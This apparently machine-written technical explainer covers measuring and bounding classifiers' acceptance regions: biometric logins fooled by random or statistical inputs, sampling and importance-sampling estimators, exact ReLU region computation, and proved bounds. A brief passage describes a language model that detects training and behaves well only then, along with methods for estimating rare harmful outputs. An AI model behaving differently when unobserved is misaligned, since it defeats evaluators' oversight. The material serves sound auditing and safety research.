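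A positive volume might still be too small to matter, so the second proposition gives a case where the volume is at least 1/2. Suppose the owner's first feature is always above 0.5, everyone else's is always below 0.5, and the other features can take any value. If the perceptron starts with its cut at 0.5 on the first feature, it makes no errors and training stops there. For any number of features, the region is then half of the cube.

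Zhao and colleagues admit that this dataset is contrived, so they also rebuilt realistic systems from four kinds of data: walking movements of 30 people (562 features), touchscreen swipes of 35 people (27 features), photographs of 100 people (512 features) and voice recordings of 118 people (1,024 features). The four types of classifier they used were a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the groups with a flat boundary; a radial SVM, whose boundary can curve; a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees; and a deep neural network.

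For each person, they trained a classifier to accept that person and reject the others, using equal numbers of genuine and impostor samples. They measured the region by submitting one million uniformly random feature lists to each classifier and averaging the results over 50 repetitions. They compared the region's size with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine samples rejected equals the share of impostor samples accepted. Each cell in the table gives the equal error rate, then the share of random feature lists accepted.

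| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 16% / 24% | 14% / 18% | 9% / 3% | 21.5% / 20% |
| Touch | 32.5% / 49% | 26.5% / 41% | 21% / 23% | 32.5% / 30% |
| Face | 5% / 15% | 4% / 1% | 3% / 78% | 9.5% / 10% |
| Voice | 3% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 11.5% / 8% |

The region was larger than the error rate in 9 of the 16 set-ups. In the worst case, the random forest for faces, an attacker who knew only the number of features and their range would need fewer than two attempts on average. This classifier had the lowest error rate of the four for faces, so a buyer comparing only error rates would have picked it.

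Acceptance rates also vary widely between people. The random forest for voices accepted 1% of random lists on average, but it accepted nearly all of them for one person and about 50% and 30% for two others.

Raising the threshold fixed the lender's network, but it hardly changed the share of random lists that either kind of SVM accepted. Of the models tested here, only random forests accepted a clearly smaller share, perhaps because the individual trees give conflicting outputs for inputs unlike any they were trained on.

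### Empty space

According to Zhao and colleagues, these results occur because training adjusts a classifier only to reduce its errors on the training examples. If the classifier accepts inputs in a part of the space with no examples, the measured error does not increase, so training does not correct this. The lender's second unit went wrong in the same way, since no applicant in the training data had a debt above 0.5.

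With many features, almost all of the space contains no samples. To estimate how much of the cube a person's samples occupy, Zhao and colleagues took the fraction of each feature's range that the samples cover and multiplied these fractions together. For the face data, the result was about 6 × 10^−98 for the owner and 10^−55 for the other people. The classifier still has to label the rest of the cube "accept" or "reject", and how it does so depends heavily on the type of classifier. So four classifiers trained on the same faces could accept anywhere from 1% to 78% of the cube, even though all had error rates below 10%.

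The explanation also predicts that a person whose own samples vary a lot will have a larger region, and that varied impostor samples will make it smaller, because they fill more of the empty space with examples to reject. Zhao and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 50 users and 50 features. As they increased the variation of one user's samples, that user's region grew to nearly the whole cube, while the user's error rates rose only slightly. When they increased the variation of everyone else's samples, the region shrank. All four types of classifier behaved this way. A simpler system, which compares each new sample with the average of the owner's samples, accepted almost no random inputs but made more ordinary errors.

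Image classifiers have a similar problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on images far from the training data, and report that this worked surprisingly well without raising the test error. But the classifier still assigns a label to a low-confidence image, so this training shrinks a label's region only if the software ignores labels below a minimum confidence.

### Training on added noise

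Zhao and colleagues propose putting examples into the empty space. For each genuine sample, they add one made-up feature list labelled "reject". They draw its values from a beta distribution, which has an adjustable shape over the range from 0 to 1, and set the shape so that values tend towards the ends of the range, especially the end further from the owner's average.

With the noise, the random forest for faces accepted 0% of random lists (to the nearest percent) instead of 78%, and its error rate stayed at 3%. In 13 of the 16 set-ups, the error rate stayed the same or fell. The largest increase was from 32.5% to 37.5%, for the deep network on touch data. In the paper's table, the region is smaller than the error rate in 14 set-ups, although the text gives 15 in one place and all 16 in another. The exceptions are the linear SVMs for faces and voices, which still accepted 11% and 6% of random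 lists.

The remedy worked much less well on random images than on random feature lists. Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 images of random pixels and had the face system extract features from them as it would from photographs. The linear SVM accepted 12% of these images, the radial SVM 9%, the random forest 2% and the deep network 10%. With beta noise, the radial SVM still accepted 9%, and the linear SVM's rate rose to 14%.

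This is because the added noise shrank the acceptance region only where it supplied examples. The feature lists of random images all fall in a tiny part of the cube, with a volume of about 10^−390, where the noise almost never lands. The rates dropped to 3% or less only after Zhao and colleagues also added the features of random images to the training data, labelled "reject".

Other researchers have since used generative networks, which learn to produce artificial samples that resemble real ones. *iCTGAN* (2022) proposes one as an alternative to beta noise in login systems that recognise people by how they walk.

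In *GANTouch* (2022), Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues tested four types of classifier on swipes from 117 people. The classifiers accepted 7–12% of ordinary impostor samples and 9–27% of uniformly random lists. Training with generated samples of both the owner and impostors lowered the range for random lists to 4–23%. The classifiers based on boosted decision trees did exceptionally well against ordinary impostors but not against random lists.

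### Whether uniform inputs are a fair test

Judging a login by how it treats uniformly random feature lists, which do not resemble any real face or voice, makes little sense for some purposes. If every input comes from a camera that checks for a live face, such lists never reach the classifier. Zhao and colleagues accept that their attack works only once someone has got past the camera or touchscreen.

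The objection is much weaker when someone can send inputs directly to the classifier, for instance through a badly configured interface. That person can choose any input, however unnatural, so what ordinary users submit is irrelevant. An input picked uniformly at random would succeed with probability equal to the volume, so a determined sender can do at least that well in a single attempt.

A sender who knows more can often do better. Agrawal and colleagues also generated feature lists from the averages and spreads of features in other datasets, and the ordinary classifiers accepted 24–34% of these. In *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* (2023), Habib, Khan and colleagues chose inputs from places where several people's samples overlap. Across five kinds of biometric data, this attack succeeded against 37% of victims at the first attempt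 and 67% within five attempts, without using any data from the victims. The best earlier method of this kind succeeded against 19% and 49%.

A large acceptance region should concern anyone whose classifier takes inputs directly, but a small one is only weak reassurance. The radial SVM for faces accepted 9% of random images even though its region filled only 1% of the cube.

An auditor can use another distribution if the uniform one doesn't fit the question. A lender who expects harder times might assume that one applicant in ten will have a debt above 0.5, with these applicants spread evenly over the upper half of the square. The network wrongly approves 9/16 of that half, or about 5.6% of all applicants.

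Sometimes it makes sense to choose a distribution wider than the range of inputs the classifier is likely to receive. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that uses clues to detect whether it is still in training and behaves well only if it is. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution broad enough to give every input it could receive in use at least a tiny probability. The inputs that trigger bad behaviour would then have some probability too, but it might be far too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

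### Plain sampling

Zhao and colleagues measured volumes by plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation. The auditor draws n inputs from the chosen distribution, counts the k that get the label, and estimates the mass as k/n. If the true mass is p, the typical error of this estimate, known as its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 random applicants, the estimate of the lender's 56% would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, and with a million, by about 0.05 points. This error does not depend on the number of features, so a million inputs give the same precision for a cube with 1,024 features as for a square. Sampling only estimates the volume, but some methods that use the weights can prove bounds on it.

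When a region's mass p is small, the error in estimating it should be measured relative to p. With n sampled inputs, this relative error is about 1/√(pn), so an estimate that is typically within 10% of the truth requires about 100/p inputs. If the classifier assigns the label to one input in a billion, that is 100 billion inputs.

With far fewer draws, the sample will probably contain no accepted input. After n draws without a hit, an auditor can still be 95% confident that the mass is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *User Authentication Using Inner-Wrist Skin Prints* applies this formula when no impostor gets past a sensor whose inner workings the testers could not adjust. After a million draws without a hit, the mass is probably below 3 in a million, but the auditor cannot tell whether it is 10^−7 or 10^−70. The bound also does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

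### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the label is more common, and then correcting for the change. It relies on the identity

P(A_y) = E_Q[ (P(x)/Q(x)) · 1{f(x) = y} ]

Here E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from Q, and the last factor is 1 if the input gets the label and 0 if not. Each input that gets the label counts in proportion to how likely it is under P compared with Q.

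Suppose only one of the lender's applicants in 10,000 has a debt above 0.5, and these applicants are again spread evenly over the upper half of the square. The chance that a random applicant is wrongly approved is then 0.0001 × 9/16, or about 1 in 18,000. A sample of 1,000 ordinary applicants would probably contain no such case. If the auditor instead draws all 1,000 from the upper half, about 560 of them will be wrongly approved. Each is given a weight of 0.0001, because the upper half is 10,000 times as likely under Q as under P. The estimate is typically within 3% of the truth. Plain sampling would need about 23 million applicants to be as accurate.

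The ideal Q would draw only inputs that get the label, in the same proportions as P. Every draw would then count for exactly P(A_y), so one would be enough. But the auditor would already have to know the region to build this Q. A badly chosen Q can make the estimate much too low without any sign of error. If the auditor had drawn only applicants with debts above 0.75, every one of them would have been wrongly approved, but the estimate would have missed the wrongful approvals with debts between 0.5 and 0.75, which are a ninth of the total.

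### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are a demanding test of these methods. A model that always writes the most likely next token is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton used three small models with 48,262 possible tokens. They chose rare tokens as labels and estimated how often a model would write each one after a random text. The texts came from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words.

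For each model and distribution, the experiment used 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, measured on about 4.3 billion random texts. The rarest tokens came up only about four times each in that many texts, so the values treated as true are rough at that end. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

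Two of the methods use importance sampling. One changes the probabilities at each position of the text separately, favouring words that raise the target token's score. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, replacing one token at a time and favouring texts with a high score for the target, so it can also find combinations of words that together raise the score. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

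Importance sampling works only if the search finds texts that produce the token, and sometimes no feasible search can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's frequency is easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely.

For such cases they propose methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it uses to compute its scores. The better method records the activations for n texts and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial sets, or about 4.3 billion when n = 65,536, and counts how many would produce the target token.

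In the tests, this method did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. However, the methods often returned zero, which the chosen error measure cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. This weakens the comparison because, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, an auditor would not have those true probabilities.

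Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that can handle zeros and an estimation method based on multilevel splitting. The method starts with activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats this until the activations produce the target token. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage. For example, nine stages that each pass a tenth give 10^−9. No stage involves a rare event, so the estimate is less likely to be zero, but it depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

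When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. For a label that would do serious harm, a method that tends to overestimate may be the better choice, as long as false alarms cause few problems.

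All these experiments concern small models and single tokens. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could block a dangerous token, and that the outputs people worry about are usually much longer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers from larger models, but they estimate a different probability. They hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model, which picks its words partly at random, gives a harmful answer. They draw answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 answers they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against 10,000 answers per request from the original model, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities.

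If a model answers partly at random, the same request can fall in more than one region, so an auditor has to decide how many answers to consider. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

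## Computing the region exactly

An auditor who has the weights of a small ReLU network can compute its acceptance region exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The network's score is linear on each of finitely many flat-sided pieces of the domain, so the auditor can find the part of each piece that the network accepts and combine those parts.

### Activation patterns

An activation pattern records which units are on (their output is positive) and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so the score is a linear function of the input. The inputs that produce the pattern satisfy one linear inequality per unit, since the weighted sum must be positive if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. Together with the inequalities for the chosen label and the domain, these describe a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. The acceptance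 region is the union of these polytopes over all patterns.

The lender's network has two units. The gap unit, ReLU(x1 − x2), is on when income exceeds debt. The debt unit, ReLU(x2 − 0.5), is on when debt exceeds 0.5. That makes four patterns:

| Gap unit | Debt unit | Score | Approves when | Area approved | Area wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.25 | never | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 − 0.25 | income ≥ debt + 0.25 | 1/4 | 0 |
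| off | on | x2 − 0.75 | debt ≥ 0.75 | 7/32 | 7/32 |
| on | on | x1 − 0.75 | income ≥ 0.75 | 3/32 | 2/32 |

Each approved piece is a trapezium, whose area is the average length of its parallel sides times the distance between them. With only the gap unit on, approved incomes span 0.75 at debt 0 and 0.25 at debt 0.5, so the area is 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. With only the debt unit on, debts run from 0.75 to 1 and incomes from 0 up to the debt, so the area is 7/8 × 1/4 = 7/32. With both on, incomes run from 0.75 to 1 and debts from 0.5 up to the income, so the area is 3/8 × 1/4 = 3/32. The total area is 8/32 + 7/32 + 3/32 = 9/16.

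The piece with only the gap unit on matches the lender's rule exactly. The piece with only the debt unit on lies entirely outside the rule, because everyone in it owes at least as much as they earn. In the piece with both units on, the rule would approve applicants in a triangle of area 1/32, where debt is at least 0.25 below income, and refuse those in the other 2/32.

The formulas also show what went wrong. When only the debt unit is on, the score rises with debt and does not depend on income. When both units are on, debt cancels out, so an applicant with income 0.8 scores 0.05 whether the debt is 0.51 or 0.79.

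The same reasoning works layer by layer in deeper networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units. Its first layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). In one activation pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. This pattern requires x > 0 and y > 0, so the first layer outputs x, y and 0. The second layer receives −x + y, y and 0, so its first unit is on only if y > x. The network outputs −x everywhere in the wedge where x > 0 and y > x.

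### Working backwards from the label

One can also start from the label and work back to the inputs. For the lender, approval means the outputs of the gap unit and the debt unit add up to at least 0.25. Going back through the ReLU step splits this condition into four cases, one for each combination of the two units being on or off. Substituting x1 − x2 and x2 − 0.5 for the two weighted sums turns the cases into the four rows of the table. A deeper network needs the same two steps for each layer, and every polytope found at one layer can split again at the layer before it.

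Forets and Schilling (2023) describe this algorithm in *The inverse problem for neural networks* and credit the basic result to Maire, who published it when most networks used smooth units instead of ReLUs. Maire therefore worked with flat-sided approximations of the units, which Forets and Schilling think may be why the result is little known. For a network with k layers of n units, there can be on the order of 2^(kn) polytopes.

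### How many patterns there are

Two units have 4 patterns, 20 units have about a million, and 100 units have about 10^30. But some of these patterns may not occur for any input. In the six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues, only 7 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur.

The number of pieces depends heavily on the number of inputs. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches between on and off at a straight line across the lender's square, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. So 20 units give at most 211 pieces instead of a million, and 1,000 units give at most about 500,000, which a computer can list. But for an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a layer of 100 units can produce all of the roughly 10^30 on/off patterns.

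*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the general bound. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of pieces grows no faster than n^(hd). This is polynomial in n when d and h are fixed, but the exponent grows with both.

### Known hardness results

An algorithm might avoid listing the patterns, but theorems about computational difficulty limit how much time that could save. The simplest question about a region is whether it is empty. An auditor usually knows that the whole region isn't empty, and would instead ask whether its faulty part is, for example by checking whether the lender's network approves anyone whose income is less than debt plus 0.25.

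Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this question is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the chosen outputs. An algorithm that always answered it in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time solutions to many other problems for which none is known. The question is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty is in finding the right activation pattern. Given that pattern, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can quickly confirm that an accepted input exists. If the number of units has a fixed limit, one can try all patterns in polynomial time.

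Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". For each of the n variables, the network adds ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which for x between 0 and 1 reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1. For each clause it subtracts a penalty, here ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The score can reach n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The region "score at least n/2" is therefore empty exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (Katz and colleagues had announced the NP-completeness result earlier, but their proof had gaps. One component that should have forced inputs close to 0 or 1 let through every value in between.)

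Having few inputs makes the problem easier, but not always easy. Froese and colleagues study whether any input vector, of any size, gives a score above 0. For a fixed number of layers, they show that every algorithm needs time that grows like n to a power proportional to d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that puzzles like the one above take exponential time. Listing all the pieces is therefore close to the best possible general method. With a single input, the problem is still NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Approximating the highest score within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

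Measuring a region is harder than finding one point in it. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how to count the inputs on a finite grid that give a stated output. They prove that this problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Their exact method uses a verification program to check whether a box contains both inputs that give the output and inputs that don't. If it does, the method halves the box and checks each half. In a small example with two inputs and a grid of 10,201 points, it finds that 8,951 points, or 87.7%, violate a safety requirement. They report that the method cannot handle even moderately large networks. On the lender's square, it could treat all points with debt above 0.75 as one box, but would have to split many boxes along the diagonal part of the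 boundary down to single grid points.

Even with a list of all the polytopes, the region's volume may be too hard to calculate. Dyer and Frieze (1988), in *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron*, proved that finding the exact volume of a single polytope from its sides or its corners is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, another #P-hard problem. The calculation is easy in two or three dimensions, and randomised methods can approximate the volume in many dimensions.

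Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the pieces is also #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. They found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, and the result holds for all of them. The count for their six-unit network ranges from 3 to 7 depending on the definition, so an auditor who reports a number of pieces should state which definition they used.

These are all worst-case results. A network trained in the ordinary way may be much easier to analyze than one built to encode a puzzle, but there is no guarantee of this.

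### Exact maps of small networks

Aircraft collision avoidance suits exact methods because the networks are small and have few inputs. In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret (2020) studied a system that advises a pilot to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. Its three inputs are the distances to the other aircraft in two directions and the angle between the two aircraft's courses. With the angle fixed, Matoba and Fleuret computed the exact regions of all five labels and drew them as a map.

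The network on the map has one layer of 16 units and, about 96% of the time, gives the same advice as the table it was trained to imitate. Earlier researchers used five layers of 25 units and reached 97–98%. Matoba and Fleuret got above 97% with a single layer of 24 units by training directly on the best advice and using the symmetry between left and right. Shrinking the network first may therefore be a practical way to make an exact audit possible, but the audit then applies only to the smaller network.

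The usual alternative is to divide the inputs into a grid. With 40 cells along each of the three inputs, at least 5.1% of the cells contained inputs with different advisories. With 200 cells along each (8 million in total), the figure was still 1.0%. A safety analysis has to assume that an aircraft in such a cell could receive any of the cell's advisories. Computing the regions exactly avoids this uncertainty, which can grow at every step of a simulated encounter.

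Matoba and Fleuret also describe a fault in a published map of an earlier, highly accurate network. The map has islands of "strong right" inside the region of "weak right", although the table has no such islands. A pilot could be told to turn strongly, then weakly, then strongly again while the danger was steadily falling. They conclude that the plausibility of the map matters more than small differences in accuracy. The map came from a fine grid, so the islands could be found without computing exact regions, but a grid could miss islands smaller than its cells.

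Later experiments with exact regions also used small networks. Zhang and colleagues gave their parking network one layer of 20 units so that they could compute exact preimages for comparison. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) reports tests on nine collision-avoidance networks with 21 units each. The exact regions averaged 131 polytopes. An approximation proved to stay inside the region needed 12, and the program found it 564 times faster on average.

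Researchers are still developing exact methods. Stargalla and colleagues list 14 algorithms that enumerate or count all the pieces of a network, the newest from 2026. Several start in one piece and repeatedly cross into neighbouring pieces until no unvisited ones are left. An auditor can then add the label's inequalities to each piece to get the acceptance region. Such algorithms can avoid checking patterns that never occur, but the lower bound of Froese and colleagues implies that they can't be fast for every network with many inputs.

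### Yes/no features

If every feature is a yes/no answer, the domain is finite. An example is the rule "accept if 2a + b + c ≥ 2", where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a is 1, the rule accepts the input whatever b and c are, which gives four accepted inputs. If a is 0, both b and c must be 1, which gives one more. The rule is therefore equivalent to "a, or both b and c" and accepts 5 of the 8 inputs.

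With 256 yes/no features there are about 10^77 inputs, too many to list, but it may be possible to count the accepted ones by rewriting the classifier as a logical circuit. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes the properties that make the counting fast. The parts that feed an "and" must share no features, so that their counts can be multiplied. The parts that feed an "or" must mention the same features and never be true together, so that their counts can be added.

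The formula "a, or both b and c" breaks the conditions on "or", since both parts are true when all three answers are yes. Adding the 4 inputs with a to the 2 with both b and c would give 6, with one input counted twice. An equivalent formula that meets all the conditions is

[a and (b or not b) and (c or not c)] or [not a and b and c]

We count by replacing each letter and each "not" term with 1, "and" with multiplication, and "or" with addition, which gives 1 × 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 5. This takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, not the number of inputs.

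The same calculation can answer other questions with different starting values. Setting "not b" to 0 gives 1 × 1 × 2 + 1 = 3, so three of the five accepted inputs have b. Using probabilities instead of ones gives the region's probability mass. If the features are independent and the chance of a yes is 10% for a and 50% each for b and c, the mass is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 32.5%, compared with a volume of 62.5%.

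The hard part is building the circuit, which can be exponentially large. Darwiche notes that the original idea was to build it once and then use it to answer many questions.

### Compiled networks

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, built such circuits for neural networks with yes/no inputs. Each unit in these networks outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, as in the rule 2a + b + c ≥ 2. They converted each unit into a circuit, connected the circuits as in the network, then converted the result into a form that allows fast counting.

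In the worst case, the circuit for a unit with n inputs needs on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, about 10^38 for 256 inputs. Whole-number weights make the conversion much easier, because it can process the inputs one by one and store only the running total. The circuit's size is then at most proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. In the example above, n is 3 and W is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6.

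Shi and colleagues tested the approach on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. They converted a network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy into a circuit with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 connections, which gives the network's exact label for each of the 10^77 possible images. Using the circuit, they found three white pixels in one image of a 0 that were enough to guarantee the label "0", whatever the other 253 pixels were. An eighth of all possible images have those three white pixels, so all of these images are in the region of "0". The researchers filled in the remaining pixels to draw something that looks like a 1, and the network still labelled it "0". They also found that some pixels never affect the label, including many along the right and bottom edges.

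They then trained two networks with the same design to distinguish 1 from 2, starting from different random weights. One was 98.18% accurate and had a circuit of 1,298 nodes, and the other was 96.93% accurate and had a circuit of 203 nodes. The minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the label, averaged over all possible images, was 11.77 for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other. On the test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. So two networks with similar accuracies can differ about threefold in the average distance from a possible image to the boundary, although the difference is smaller for real digits.

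Other classifiers may need their weights rounded before they can be converted. In a separate test with single units distinguishing 0 from 1, weights with two digits of precision kept the accuracy at 98.6%, and one digit gave about 97.8%. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding can change the region, so the audit applies exactly only if the lender or phone maker uses the rounded classifier.

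*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) cites methods for networks whose weights take only two values and for networks that use low-precision numbers. Most of these methods check a stated property instead of describing the whole region.

### Models that give their regions directly

Some simpler models don't need these methods. A linear model, for example, accepts every input on one side of a flat boundary, so within a box-shaped domain its region is a single polytope that the auditor can write down from the weights. Computing the polytope's volume exactly can still be hard when there are many features.

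The region is even easier to compute for a single decision tree. Darwiche's example tree classifies patients as "yes" or "no" by age and body mass index (BMI). The paths to "yes" give the region: under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, from 18 to under 40 with at least 27, and from 40 upwards with at least 25. Each path describes a box or a union of boxes, and different paths never overlap. The auditor can therefore find the region's volume by multiplying the side lengths of each box and adding the results, however many features there are.

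A random forest loses this advantage because its trees vote. One can combine the trees into a circuit, but the circuit may lack the properties that make calculations fast. The face-login forest that accepted 78% of random feature lists had 100 trees. Measuring the "accept" region of any one tree would have been easy, but the forest's region depends on how the boxes of all 100 overlap.

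## Bounding the region with proof

When a network is too large for exact methods, an auditor can bound its acceptance region with two simpler sets. An under-approximation is a set that provably lies inside the region, and an over-approximation is a set that provably contains it. The network therefore accepts every input in the under-approximation and rejects every input outside the over-approximation. For inputs between the two, the auditor can query the network for the label of any single input but has no proof that covers them as a group.

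Finding a fault and ruling one out require different bounds. The auditor proves a fault by finding a block of inputs in the under-approximation that should be refused, since the network accepts every input there. To prove that a certain kind of bad input never gets the label, the auditor needs an over-approximation that contains no input of that kind. An under-approximation without bad inputs is not enough, since they may be in the part of the region it misses.

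### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation avoids working through all the activation patterns by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z stays between l and u for every input in the domain. If l is at least 0, the unit simply outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Otherwise the unit is "unstable", and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line connects the unit's outputs at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the bend at zero, and the auditor is free to choose its slope.

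Substituting these lines for the units, layer by layer from the output back to the input, gives two linear functions of the input that bound the score from below and above. Where a unit lowers the score, the lower function uses that unit's upper line. Wherever the lower function is at least 0, so is the score, and the network accepts. These inputs form a polytope inside the region. The inputs where the upper function is at least 0 form a polytope that contains the region.

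With several labels, the auditor bounds the chosen label's lead over each rival, and each rival adds one side to the polytope. In the parking example of Zhang and colleagues, lots 1 and 2 meet at x1 = 1. The first pass proves that the network scores lot 1 above lot 2 up to a line from x1 = 0.72 on the bottom edge to 0.97 at the top of the lot. The upper bound gives a second line, from 1.24 to 1.16, so the network's actual border lies between the two lines.

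A cruder method passes only a minimum and a maximum from each layer to the next. In the lender's network, the gap unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the debt unit between 0 and 0.5, so this method gives an upper bound of 1.25 on the score. Reaching that score would require an applicant to have both no debt and the maximum debt. Adding the two upper lines, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and x2/2, cancels the debt terms and bounds the score by 0.5·x1 + 0.25. This is at most 0.75, the true maximum.

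### Bounding the lender's region

Over the whole square, the gap unit's sum ranges from −1 to 1 and the debt unit's from −0.5 to 0.5, so both units are unstable. With a lower slope of 1 for the gap unit and 0 for the debt unit, the score is at least x1 − x2 − 0.25. The network therefore approves wherever income exceeds debt by at least 0.25, a region with an area of 0.281. No other pair of slopes gives a larger proven region. The upper function, 0.5·x1 + 0.25, is positive everywhere, so the over-approximation is the whole square, and the auditor can't yet prove that the network refuses anyone.

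The proved set happens to match the set the lender wants to approve, so an auditor who inspected only the proved set would find nothing wrong.

The auditor can tighten the bounds by splitting the square where the debt unit switches on. In the lower half, this unit is off, and the auditor can again use a slope of 1 for the gap unit to prove approval where income is at least 0.25 above debt. This region now has an area of 0.25. In the upper half, the score is ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 − 0.75, and the auditor can use a slope of 0 to prove approval for every debt of at least 0.75, which adds another 0.25. The slope has to change between the halves because a slope of 1 in the upper half would prove approval only for incomes of at least 0.75, half as large an area.

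| Units split | Under-approximation | Over-approximation | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.281 | 1.0 | 0.719 |
| debt unit | 0.50 | 0.914 | 0.414 |
| both | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 |

All the approvals proved in the upper half are wrong, so one split is enough to prove most of the network's fault. The split also gives the first proofs of refusal, which cover anyone in the lower half whose debt exceeds their income by more than 0.125 and anyone in the upper half whose income plus twice their debt is below 1.25. The approvals still unproved form a small square with incomes above 0.75 and debts between 0.5 and 0.75. Splitting the gap unit as well leaves no relaxed units, so both bounds equal the exact region.

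### How PREMAP works

PREMAP automates this procedure for either bound. For an under-approximation it takes these steps:

1. Relax the network over the whole domain, which gives a first polytope.
2. Draw random inputs in each subregion and count how many the network accepts and how many lie in the polytope. The difference, scaled by the subregion's volume, estimates how much of the acceptance region the polytope misses.
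3. Split the subregion with the largest estimated gap in two.
4. Relax the network again in both parts and adjust the slopes to make each polytope as large as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the polytopes cover a target share of the region or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The parts never overlap, and each has its own valid polytope, so the union of the polytopes is a valid bound after every round. The bound is looser if the auditor stops early.

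A split can halve the range of one input feature or separate the cases where one unit is on or off. Halving features works well when there are few of them, but halving each of d features once produces 2^d parts, which is too many for images. PREMAP tries each feature and picks the one with the largest estimated gain, but early polytopes often miss their subregion entirely, so every choice seems to gain nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give credit for sampled inputs that come close to satisfying the inequalities. This roughly halved the average time to compute under-approximations for three controllers.

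For images, PREMAP splits a unit that is on for about half of the sampled inputs. That unit then needs no relaxation in either part. In deeper layers, the border between the inputs that turn a unit on and those that leave it off is bent, so PREMAP cuts along a flat approximation of it.

The split also contains information about other units. Where the chosen unit is off, its sum z is at most 0. Adding βz, with β at least 0, to a lower bound on the score therefore keeps the bound valid, but changes the coefficients that reach earlier layers. PREMAP searches for slopes and values of β that enlarge the final polytope. A yes-or-no count of the sampled inputs in the polytope doesn't change when a slope moves slightly, so PREMAP guides the search with a smooth count instead.

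### Proved sets and estimated volumes

Sampling affects where PREMAP splits, which slopes it picks and when it stops, but not whether the polytopes are valid. Even if an unlucky sample leads to a bad split and a small polytope, the network still accepts every input in that polytope.

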